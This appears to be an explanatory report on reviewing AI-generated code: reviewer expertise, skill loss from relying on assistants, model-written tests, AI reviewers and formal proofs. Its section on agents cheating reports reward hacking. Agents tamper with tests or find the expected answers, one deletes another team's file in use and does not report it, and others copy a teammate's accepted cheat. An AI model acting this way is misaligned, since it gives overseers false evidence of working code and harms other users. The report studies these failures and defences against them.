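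People outside a project's core team also skip its automatic checks more often. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way* (2026) reports that they merged 19.1% of agents' pull requests without running any checks, compared with 11.2% for core developers. Running a check takes no special skill, so a project could remove this difference by making checks compulsory.

### Experienced users of agents

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers far more people, drawing on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model read each session and rated the user's expertise in that task. An experienced engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if they knew exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow and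 noticed when it broke one.

Anthropic counted a session as a *verified success* if the user appeared to get what they wanted and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's confirmation. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rates were 4% for novices and 15% for experts. These figures adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value and whether the user worked in software.

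Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, which suggests that people need working knowledge of the task more than mastery. Being a programmer by profession mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

The measures of expertise and success overlap. The model rated users partly by whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them, so a session that went badly for some other reason could make its user look like a novice. Asking for tests made users look more expert and also produced the evidence needed for a verified success. More importantly, success here means only that people got what they asked for. The upload function would have counted as a success, since it passed its test and the programmer committed it. The small gap in success between programmers and other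 people is therefore no reason to think that their code was equally safe.

According to Blockchain News, Anthropic found that new users let the agent take every action without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

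This may be a sensible change of method. A user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing one, but once approval requests are switched off, the user has to watch and interrupt. Experienced users may also give the agent longer jobs, which leave more time in each turn for something to go wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* makes less of the increase, saying that these users don't intervene "much more often". We can't judge the quality of this supervision from the figures, because they don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments or which errors they missed.

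Experience here also means practice with the tool, so a beginner who uses it every day soon counts as experienced. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reprinted by The Greek Courier, Anthropic warns that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default setting they disliked. Anthropic has since made an automatic mode the default on several of its plans, so how often people use it will be an even weaker sign of how much they trust the agent.

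### When experts are not enough

Experts can trust agents too much, and practice may encourage this. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people who rated themselves more skilled with language models took longer to find errors in the code they had generated, about 35% longer for each point of self-rated skill. This is only weak evidence, because the researchers had not planned the analysis and the sample was small. But in Bappy and colleagues' study, most of the professional engineers left security weaknesses in code just after an interview about security.

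Skilled users also give themselves more to check. In Anthropic's data, a typical expert's prompt led to 12 actions and about 3,200 words of output, while a novice's led to five actions and about 600 words. An expert would have to check more than five times as fast as a novice to keep up with their agent. Experts may be able to skip much of the output safely, but only if they judge correctly which parts to skip.

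A single change can draw on more subjects than one reviewer knows. An agent asked for an upload page might write Python, change a database, adjust the server's settings and add encryption. Suppose a change draws on five areas, and a reviewer has an 80% chance of knowing each one well enough to judge it. If these chances are independent, the reviewer is fully qualified for only 0.8^5, or about 33%, of such changes. If a second reviewer is equally likely to know each area, independently of the first, the chance that at least one of them knows a given area rises to 96%, and together they can cover about 82% of the changes.

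Real colleagues would add less than this, because people on the same team tend to know the same things. Programmers have always needed help with unfamiliar subjects, but as Spinellis argues, an agent can get them past a part they don't understand, so they may never realize that the change needed a second reviewer.

### How large the effect is

Among people who can already program, the clearest measured benefit of skill is speed. Each additional point of self-rated skill came with 37% less time per planted error. In real use of agents, people with a working knowledge of the task achieve verified success about twice as often as novices, and people with more expertise do only slightly better than that. Years of experience alone have a small and uncertain effect, so a company should not choose reviewers by seniority.

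None of these figures shows how many more faults a skilled reviewer catches. Oertel and colleagues combined speed and errors found into one measure, so their result could mean that skilled people find more errors or find the same ones sooner. Nobody seems to have given beginners, experienced programmers and security specialists the same faulty code from a current agent and counted what each group found. Nobody seems to have run such a test with people who had maintained the codebase for years, either.

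The company with the upload page therefore has no estimate of how much safer a specialist's review would make the page. Asking a specialist would still be reasonable, because seeing the fault takes some knowledge of security.

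## Whether relying on assistants weakens the skill that review needs

A company can have a security specialist review its upload page only if someone has learned how to do such reviews. Most experienced programmers learned by writing code, watching it fail and working out why. Assistants now do much of that work, so in ten years fewer people may have the skills to review code.

The argument has five steps:

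1. Reviewing code well takes skill.
2. Programmers gain and keep much of this skill by writing and debugging code.
3. Assistants now do much of the writing and debugging.
4. Programmers who rely on assistants therefore learn less, or forget some of what they knew.
5. As a result, they miss more faults when they review code.

The first step has some support, since people who rated themselves more skilled found planted errors faster. Survey evidence supports the third. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again six months later, and 82% said they spent less time writing code when they used an assistant. Experiments have tested the second and fourth steps together, mostly on people learning something new. The fifth is an inference, since no published study appears to have compared reviewers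 who have relied on assistants for years with similar reviewers who have not.

The fourth step also combines two claims. A beginner who hands all debugging to an assistant may never learn to debug, while an expert who does the same may get out of practice. There is much more evidence about beginners.

### Learning a new library with an assistant

The best-known experiment on programmers, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), involved 52 people who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several jobs at once. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, though more than half had coded for at least seven years.

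Participants had up to 35 minutes in total for two tasks: writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and fetching records while handling missing ones. Half of them had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could write complete and correct solutions if asked. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible and said a quiz would follow. Nobody could use AI for the quiz, which tested debugging, code reading and understanding of Trio's main ideas.

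The average quiz score was 50% with the assistant and 67% without it, a gap of 17 percentage points that Shen and Tamkin call a 17% difference. In relative terms, the group with the assistant scored about a quarter lower. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points, so its figures don't quite agree. With only 52 people, the true gap could plausibly be from about 4 to 30 percentage points.

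People with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. The assistant did help people finish. Everyone who had it completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them unaided. This matters for review because the debugging questions asked people to find and explain faults. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, and each type of question made up only part of a short quiz.

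They also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the people with the assistant into six patterns of use.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
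| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The table is a poor basis for advice because the groups are tiny, and the best score is the average of two people. Participants also chose how to use the assistant. Someone who was already lost would be more likely to ask for one repair after another, which would explain both the slowest time and the lowest score. Anthropic says the analysis does not show that the patterns caused the scores. The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about the same as those with no assistant, so there is no clear gain in learning even from this careful use.

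The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap lasts. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested people again after two days. Their 55 computer science students solved three short C programming problems, some with ChatGPT and some with ordinary web search. Those with ChatGPT scored higher on the problems (89% against 69%) but remembered less about them, scoring 41% against 53% immediately afterwards and 39% against 52% two days later. Both groups forgot very little between the tests, so the students with ChatGPT had apparently taken in less to begin with. Some questions were about details of the students' own solutions, and forgetting those is less serious than failing to learn how to program.

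Results from whole courses are more reassuring. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, combined ten studies of programming classes with 1,069 learners. They measured effects as *Hedges' g*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. When students took the exam without AI, those who had learned with it scored almost the same as the others (g = −0.06). If the typical spread is 15 marks, that is a loss of less than one mark, with a plausible range from five marks lower to four marks higher. On the same scale, Shen and Tamkin's gap is about 11 marks. Students who could also use AI in the exam scored about 11 marks higher than those without it.

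Students in the courses may have done better because they knew they would face an exam and because a teacher had often planned how they would use AI. Shen and Tamkin's participants earned a flat fee and were told to hurry. A programmer with a deadline is probably more like them, since few employers test what their staff have learned from a task.

### Practice over months and years

Skill takes years to build, so the most useful studies would follow programmers over a long period and test them without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) comes closest. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and rated contests, from 2018 to 2025. Some also reached the finals of two international student competitions, where contestants work under supervision and cannot use AI.

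Yao could not see who used AI and instead looked for traces of it in practice records. Someone working alone often submits a solution, sees it fail, changes a line and tries again a minute later, while someone who pastes in an assistant's answer tends to succeed on the first attempt. Yao combined three measures into a *signature* of AI use: more problems solved on the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem and fewer quick retries.

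Ordinary users with a stronger signature after ChatGPT's release tended to improve more slowly. An increase of one standard deviation in the signature corresponded to a rating gain about 18 points smaller, a difference equal to 6% of the average gain. The signature had no clear relationship with improvement among people who had reached the supervised finals. Among finalists in the university competition who had started competing since AI tools arrived, those whose practice had shifted furthest towards the signature tended to be in teams that scored higher without AI.

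Yao's explanation is that some people let AI replace their own effort when they practise, while others still do the work and use AI for hints, explanations and checks. Both groups leave the same traces online, but people who skipped the work rarely get through qualifying rounds without AI, so most finalists are people who did it.

Programmers also solve more problems on the first attempt as they get better, so the finalists with the strongest shift may have improved the most with or without AI. Yao replies that if the shift only measured improvement, it should go with faster progress among ordinary users too, but it went with slower progress. This is a fair reply, but the result for finalists is borderline statistically significant, and the start of the change in practice habits did not closely match the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. The study makes it plausible that AI helps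 some committed learners, but does not show how many.

Other long studies of programmers have not measured skill. Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, examined two years of activity logs from 800 developers and found that AI users produced much more code and deleted much more. Vella and Blincoe asked their engineers about skill but left the answers out of their paper.

Studies outside programming offer partial evidence. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers drafted better documents with AI. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers did better than colleagues who had never had the tool, but junior lawyers did no better on average. The juniors' scores were more often either good or poor, which would fit with some having learned from the AI and others having let it do their work. In a study of high-school mathematics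 by Bastani and colleagues, ordinary ChatGPT raised practice grades by 48% but lowered grades on exams taken without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints raised practice grades without that loss.

The clearest sign that experts can lose a skill comes from medicine. After hospitals introduced AI help for colonoscopies, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Spotting a growth on a screen also differs from reasoning about code, though it is somewhat similar to scanning a long diff for something odd.

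People who rely on assistants may also become less persistent. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people, in which those who had received AI help later did worse without it and gave up more often. The tasks included mathematics and reading but not programming. If the result holds for code, it would matter for faults like the one in Vendetect, where the first plausible explanation was wrong and someone had to keep looking.

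### Cognitive debt

Programmers can keep their general skill and still lose track of the system they work on. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, describes a team of students who built a product quickly and got stuck in week eight, when simple changes began to break things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together.

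Storey calls this *cognitive debt*, meaning the loss of a team's shared understanding of its software. Other researchers use the term for individuals, including students who delegate so often that they become less able to work alone and then delegate more. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) covers both uses by defining it as the gap between the understanding a person or team has and the understanding their work requires.

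The difference between individuals and teams matters because no one has ever understood all of a large system. If one programmer doesn't know how the upload page works, a colleague can explain it. Suppose a team has four people, each of whom understands half of the code, independently of the others. About 6% of the code (0.5^4) is then understood by no one. If each person understands only a quarter of the code, that share rises about fivefold, to 32% (0.75^4).

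This debt is easy to miss until somebody has to change the code, because the code runs and passes its tests. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), students had a weaker understanding of programs they had built with coding agents, which made those programs harder to extend. Tavantzis and colleagues quote a practitioner who contrasts a ten-minute repair by someone who understands a system with a four-hour investigation when no one does.

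Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by people who work in software. The sources show what practitioners worry about but not how common the problem is. The number of articles peaked the month after Storey, a co-author of the review, popularized the term in a post, so some writers may have been fitting their experience to a new name.

A skilled team can clear cognitive debt by reading the code, tracing what it does and asking whoever made the decisions. A team that never learned to debug will find this much harder. The practitioners suggest ways to avoid the debt, such as keeping each change small enough to read in one sitting, recording why the team chose a design, and rotating reviewers so that more people know each part. One suggests having the agent quiz programmers and save a change only once they can explain it. These ideas are sensible, but the review contains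 no tests of whether they work.

Storey opposes having AI write the explanations as well as the code, which Monperrus proposed as a way to replace the knowledge that spreads through code review. Storey argues that a team can then have excellent documentation that nobody has absorbed, which makes the gap in understanding harder to notice.

### Where future reviewers will come from

If companies hire fewer beginners now, there will be fewer experienced reviewers later, even if AI doesn't harm anyone's learning. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. Employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among their less exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

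These occupations include more than programming, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not proof that AI caused the decline. The pattern is weaker when they account for education, and some of the differences began before generative AI. Higher interest rates, which discourage hiring, could also explain the decline, but in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) the same economists argue that rates are a poor explanation for why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring.

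For software in particular, *A proposal* (2026), a blog post about hiring junior engineers, cites the same research as finding that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak. It also reports that juniors fell from 27% to 9% of the engineers Anthropic hires. A falling share need not mean fewer juniors. The same drop would occur if a company tripled its hiring and gave every extra job to an experienced engineer. According to Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026), US software job listings have been recovering, led by senior and AI-related roles.

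Each company has a reason to leave training to others. A junior engineer takes up an experienced colleague's time for years and may then move to a competitor, and an agent can do much of the simple work that used to make training juniors worthwhile. If most companies stop training them, all companies will later compete for the same few reviewers.

Volunteer projects have a similar problem with mentoring. Google Summer of Code pays newcomers to work on open-source software under experienced mentors, and some later become mentors themselves. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026), by Xing, Feng and colleagues, draws on the mentors' private mailing list from November 2022 to March 2026 and on interviews with 15 mentors and administrators.

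Mentors used to judge newcomers by their proposals and first contributions, but mentors can now learn much less from these. One mentor accepted an applicant with a good proposal and then found that the person couldn't use Git. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and received an AI-generated answer. A third described debugging alongside a newcomer as hard mental work that had taught them both, and mentors worried that newcomers now skip it. One newcomer told a mentor that they couldn't submit more changes until their AI allowance was renewed.

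Mentors therefore spend more time checking and less time teaching. One organisation left the programme because it could not keep up. But AI helped with routine coordination and gave newcomers quicker feedback. One mentor used it to prepare introductory material and could answer newcomers' questions quickly.

Xing and colleagues didn't interview newcomers or test anyone's skill, so their study can't show how much people learned. Its most useful finding is that a rule requiring newcomers to understand their code was easier to enforce than a ban on AI. Mentors found a ban nearly impossible to enforce because they couldn't prove who had written the code, but they could check understanding by asking newcomers to explain the code. These conversations were also a form of teaching. Some mentors now hold them over a shared screen, which makes it harder to paste in a chatbot's answer.

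### What people may gain instead

Beginners can also learn from AI. An assistant will explain an unfamiliar function at any hour, as often as they ask, and they may find this easier than interrupting a busy colleague. Jahan and colleagues surveyed professional developers in Bangladesh, and 73% agreed that AI may harm collaboration, learning or the growth of skills, but participants also described learning from it.

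*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the gains. It reports an August 2026 survey that asked developers at Microsoft what they could now do at work because of AI that they couldn't do before. Of the 331 answers analysed, 45% described doing familiar work faster. Another 36.9% described work that had been out of reach or not worth the effort, and 12.4% described new kinds of work, such as directing agents.

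One developer was now contributing to the visible part of a website without having had time to learn the tools for it. Another set up the automatic systems that release software, which they had previously lacked the skills to do. Others said that they could find their way around an unfamiliar codebase in half an hour instead of several days, or that they had asked AI to design a series of exercises for them.

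These answers are encouraging about what people can produce, but they don't show that people can judge it. A developer who builds a web page without learning the tools is poorly equipped to review it. Choudhuri and colleagues expect some developers to improve their judgement as they work with AI and others to become "hollow orchestrators", who approve work that they can no longer assess. The survey can't show which outcome is more common. It asked only about new abilities, which gave people little reason to mention lost ones, and fewer than one in ten of the developers invited replied.

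Some people expect programmers to develop better judgement because they type less code. Vella and Blincoe found that engineers' attention had shifted from writing code to directing, evaluating and correcting what AI produces. Someone who assesses ten designs a week might learn more about design than someone who spends the week coding one. But people learn from their judgements only if they find out when they were wrong, and with security faults that may take years.

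Another reply is that some of the lost skills will no longer matter, just as few programmers today need assembly language. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) describes a future in which agents hold the knowledge of software engineering and people know their organisation and its goals. Memorising the exact wording of a language's commands is probably becoming less valuable, and Shen and Tamkin left it out of their quiz for much the same reason. But someone who knew only the company's goals would not see the danger of `../settings.py`, because that takes engineering knowledge. That division of labour is safe only if the agents, or other automatic checks, can find such faults without human help.

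Until they can, a company could borrow a principle from education. Yao cites a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that suggests allowing unlimited AI on coursework when the main assessment forbids it. An employer could likewise let programmers use agents freely but occasionally ask them to find a planted fault without an agent's help. This would take a few hours a month, and the company would learn whether its reviewers were getting worse before an attacker exploited a fault they had missed.

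## Whether tests, proofs and AI reviewers can replace a skilled reader

If skilled reviewers become scarcer while the amount of code keeps growing, companies will have more reason to leave the checking to machines. Tests, AI reviewers and formal proofs can find faults in code that no person has read. But somebody has to know what the software is supposed to do, and the harder that is to know, the more skill the company will still need.

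### Tests written by the same model

Suppose the upload page should accept files of up to 1,000 kilobytes, and a model writes this function:

```python
def accepts(size):
    return size < 1000
```

The function wrongly rejects a file of exactly 1,000 kilobytes. The programmer then asks the same model for tests, and it writes:

```python
assert accepts(999) == True
assert accepts(1000) == False
```

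Each line, called an *assertion*, gives an input and the answer the function should return. Both tests pass. The second uses the one input that exposes the fault, but it gives the wrong answer as the correct one. The tests also run every line of the function, so its *coverage*, the share of the code that tests run, is 100%.

This can happen because a model bases what it writes on the text already in its context, which here includes the faulty function. A model that misread "up to" while writing the code may misread it the same way while writing the tests. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes a case in which a model mistook a fault for intended behaviour and wrote a test that required it.

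In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much existing code affects the tests a model writes. They had five models write solutions to short Python tasks, kept only faulty solutions, and asked the same models for tests. Tests that a model wrote in the same conversation as the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests it wrote in a fresh conversation from the task description alone.

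Once a model could see the code, it made little use of the description. Tests written from both caught only about two percentage points more of the faults than tests written from the code alone. Asking the models to reason step by step did not close the gap, and neither did writing more tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many tests when told to check its own work, but they caught fewer faults than the tests it wrote from the description. Coverage was above 90% in almost every case, so it did not reveal that the tests were missing faults.

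A company can therefore improve its tests with little effort by having a model write them before the code, or in a separate session. Even then, the tests in this experiment missed three-quarters of the faults.

In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) found much lower rates for harder faults. They collected 73,785 faulty programs, discarded those that many tests could expose, and kept the hardest remaining fault for each task and model. Sets of model-written tests chosen for high coverage included an input that triggered the fault about a third of the time, but they detected only 1–2% of the faults. In roughly 19 of every 20 cases where a test made the program go wrong, the assertions failed to detect the error.

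These rates don't apply to generated code in general, because the researchers removed the easy faults, which were the majority. The models were also small, and the tasks were short exercises. The rates may also be low because, as Konstantinou and colleagues point out, many test-writing tools assume the existing code is right, since they are meant to warn programmers when a later change alters what it does. When Hamidi and colleagues hid the code and had the models work out the expected answers from the task description, detection improved by about 6.6 percentage points on average. They conclude that people still need to check the assertions.

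Models can write good tests when somebody tells them what went wrong. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), model-written tests caught 20 of 29 real bugs in Python projects, while the projects' own human-written tests caught five. But the model had seen a description of each bug and its repair, and the people had written general tests without knowing about the bugs. This is a good reason to have a model write a test after each repair, so that the same fault can't return unnoticed.

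Checking assertions takes less programming skill than checking code. A manager who knows the size limit could see that `accepts(1000) == False` is wrong without knowing how the function works. A missing test is harder to notice. The manager would not notice the lack of a test for a file called `../settings.py` unless they knew why someone might send such a file. Tests can therefore replace much of a reviewer's knowledge of Python, but not their knowledge of the business or of security.

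### When an agent cheats on the check

A model can also pass a check without doing the work, as StrongDM's agents did. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. The model might tamper with the tests, find the expected answers, or reach the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports how often AI agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. A model's developer is a poor predictor of its rate, since two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs.

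Faisal describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up storage space that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report doing so. It would have passed a check that measured only free space. Agents may cheat less often in everyday work than in scenarios built to catch them, but the differences between models are large enough to affect which model a company should choose.

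*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) shows how far cheating can inflate a pass rate. The security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and examined the record of every run. The models passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating, so more than a third of the passes were false. Explicit instructions and warnings reduced cheating considerably, but the strictest version still left eight models with false passes and made four models cheat more. The tasks were hacking exercises whose solutions were sometimes on the internet, so the rates for ordinary programming may be quite different.

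Agents that work together can also copy one another's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments in which a third of agents cheated when told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. A company that rejects such code should also remove it from any record that other agents can read.

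StrongDM makes this kind of cheating harder by keeping test scenarios where agents can't see them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in tasks and automatically records whether the agent takes them, because both people and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting cheating. Building such checks takes considerable skill, but one specialist can build them for a whole company. The programmers who use them need less expertise, although someone still has to investigate when code passes unexpectedly.

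### What AI reviewers find

An AI reviewer can flag possible errors in code without a list of expected answers. It may be a different model from the one that wrote the code, or the same model with new instructions. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared these arrangements on 30 texts: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the texts and then planted five errors in each.

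In the table, *recall*, or the hit rate, is the share of planted errors that a review found. *Precision* is the share of a reviewer's objections that matched a planted error.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, in the session where it wrote the text | 26.2% | 28.3% |
| Claude, reviewing a second time in that session | 21.0% | 22.7% |
| Claude, in a new session | 31.5% | 27.1% |
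| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 39.8% |

Starting a new session made little difference, and asking Claude to look again in the same session made its review worse. GPT-5.4 found the most errors but missed 60% of them. About 70% of all objections matched no planted error, though some may have been about real mistakes Claude made when it first wrote the text.

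Song also tested pairs of reviews. One review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two by Claude found 64 (42.7%). The second model may have helped mainly because it was a better reviewer, rather than because it was a different model. A single GPT-5.4 review also found 64 errors, and two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, with a difference that could easily be due to chance.

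The two models also tended to miss the same errors. In that comparison, Claude missed 63% of the errors and GPT-5.4 missed 57%. If their misses had been independent, about 36% of the errors (0.63 × 0.57) would have been missed by both models, but 43% were. Each AI reviewer a company adds is therefore likely to catch fewer additional errors than one would expect from its own recall.

The experiment has serious weaknesses. The texts were in Korean but many of Claude's reviews were in English, so the program that matched objections to errors may have missed some correct objections. On the code alone, Claude in a new session had higher precision than GPT-5.4 (47% against 36%) and only slightly lower recall (37% against 40%), even though GPT-5.4 had also seen the original request. But the experiment included only ten pieces of code, so these results are little evidence either way on whether a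 second model helps with reviewing code.

Results on real defects are no better. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the best AI reviewers caught about a third of the known defects in 584 pull requests. Most of the reviewers could only read the code, so agents that can also run it may do better. Google's Gemini Code Assist caught only 8.1% of the defects, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged the tool by its comments would think highly of it without learning that it had missed 92% of the defects. To measure how many defects the tool misses, the team would have to try it on code whose defects are already known.

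An earlier version of the benchmark, *CR-Bench* (2026), found that AI reviewers caught severe defects more often than minor ones but tended to miss defects that depended on something outside the diff. AI reviewers may also be poor at noticing what a change lacks. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), a quarter of people's comments concerned something missing, compared with 5% of the AI reviewers'. But that study covered instruction files for coding agents, not program code.

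People and AI reviewers also notice different things in ordinary code. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* found that ChatGPT made only 10% of the suggestions that human reviewers made, but about 40% of the extra issues it raised were meaningful. An AI reviewer can therefore be useful even if it can't replace a person.

A current AI model would probably flag the directory traversal fault in the upload function, which many programmers would miss, because the weakness is well known and the whole fault is visible in two lines. But a model given only the diff would have no information about how the site's framework and server treat uploaded files. AI review can make up for some of a reviewer's ignorance of common faults, but it is a weaker substitute for knowing the codebase.

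### People and AI reviewing together

People and AI reviewers might do best together if they notice different faults. OpenAI tested this in 2024 with a model trained to criticise code from ChatGPT. Paid reviewers who used the model's critiques caught about as many bugs as the model did alone but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist, so they were useful mainly for removing false alarms.

Newer results are mixed. The 29 professional developers who started from an AI review found no additional serious problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* also cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests. Developers in that study acted on many automated comments, but pull requests took longer on average to close.

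Developers reject most of what AI reviewers suggest. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted 16.6% of AI agents' suggestions and 56.5% of people's. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a six-week trial at two organisations, in which reviewers accepted about 18% of AI comments on how the code was organised but only 5% of those on what it did. Developers may have rejected some good advice, but someone still has to spend time sorting through the AI's suggestions.

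For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Of those surveyed, 82% had used AI for code review. Among the users asked for details, 79% used it to understand a change and guide their own reading, and 46% had it draft comments, then chose which to post. Only 23% let it post comments automatically.

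Most people who used AI for code review thought it had improved their reviews, with 78% reporting better quality and 68% reporting more speed. But they reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the number of pull requests than people who didn't use it, perhaps because the busiest reviewers are the most likely to turn to AI.

More than half of the same developers (54%) said that the AI comments failed to cover every important issue at least half the time, and 46% worried just as often that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Newman and colleagues collected useful remedies for inaccurate or long-winded comments, such as giving the tool a project's own rules, but found none for relying on the tool too much.

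AI changed which skills reviewers needed. In the survey, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns, such as whether a change has a sensible design and solves the right problem. A beginner can't easily take over that work, because it requires knowledge of the codebase and its purpose. The survey also found that 62% felt their exchanges with authors had become less like mentoring.

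JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) proposes tools that mark the risky parts of a change for reviewers, because every line a model writes looks equally reliable. This could save a skilled reviewer a lot of reading. But people who follow such markings tend to overlook problems elsewhere, so a fault in a part marked as safe would be even harder to catch.

Some companies leave the review to the same agents that wrote the code. In a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on agents to review code those agents had written (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents*). The survey had only 377 respondents, and its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it benefits if companies decide they need a separate reviewer. Song's results suggest that self-review has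 some use, since Claude found over a quarter of the errors in its own work, but that it leaves many faults for someone else to find.

In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all generated code before merging it, and 74% said a person always or usually checked what an AI review tool flagged. Checking the flagged lines removes false alarms, but it can't catch faults the tool missed. If the tool finds a third of the defects and a person looks only at its findings, the other two-thirds get through, however skilled that person is.

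A company could measure this loss by recording which defects reach its customers, but only 22% of respondents said their organisations did so. Respondents also disagreed about who would be responsible when one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automatic system merges it, with 48% choosing the person who requested the change and 14% the person who approved it.

### Proving that code is correct

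A formal proof can show that a program behaves correctly for every possible input, including those nobody thought to test. Somebody first writes a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do. A person or a model then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and a program called a *proof checker* checks each logical step and accepts or rejects the proof. If the checker accepts it, people can know that the program meets the specification without reading the program or the proof. Trail of Bits argues that programmers will need such tools before they can stop reviewing generated code.

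The weak point is the specification. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that each number in the result must be no larger than the next. This program meets that specification:

```python
def sort(numbers):
    return []
```

An empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order, so the proof is valid even though the program throws away all the data. The company can add requirements, but a wrong program can still meet several of the obvious ones. Each row in this table also includes the requirements above it.

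| Requirement | A wrong program that still meets it |
|---|---|
| The result is in order | Always returns an empty list |
| The result has the same length as the input | Returns the right number of zeros |
| The result contains the same values as the input | Turns `[2, 1, 1]` into `[1, 2, 2]` |
| Each value occurs as often as in the input | None |

The last requirement works because a given collection of numbers has only one sorted order. But the specification doesn't cover speed. A program could meet it by trying every arrangement until it found one in order, even though 20 different numbers have about 2.4 billion billion arrangements.

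A reviewer checking this specification needs to imagine wrong results and ask whether the specification would rule them out, much as a good tester would, but doesn't need to know any sorting method. An agent that looks for loopholes in tests may also look for them in specifications. If a model writes both the code and the specification, it may repeat a misunderstanding in both, as it can with code and tests.

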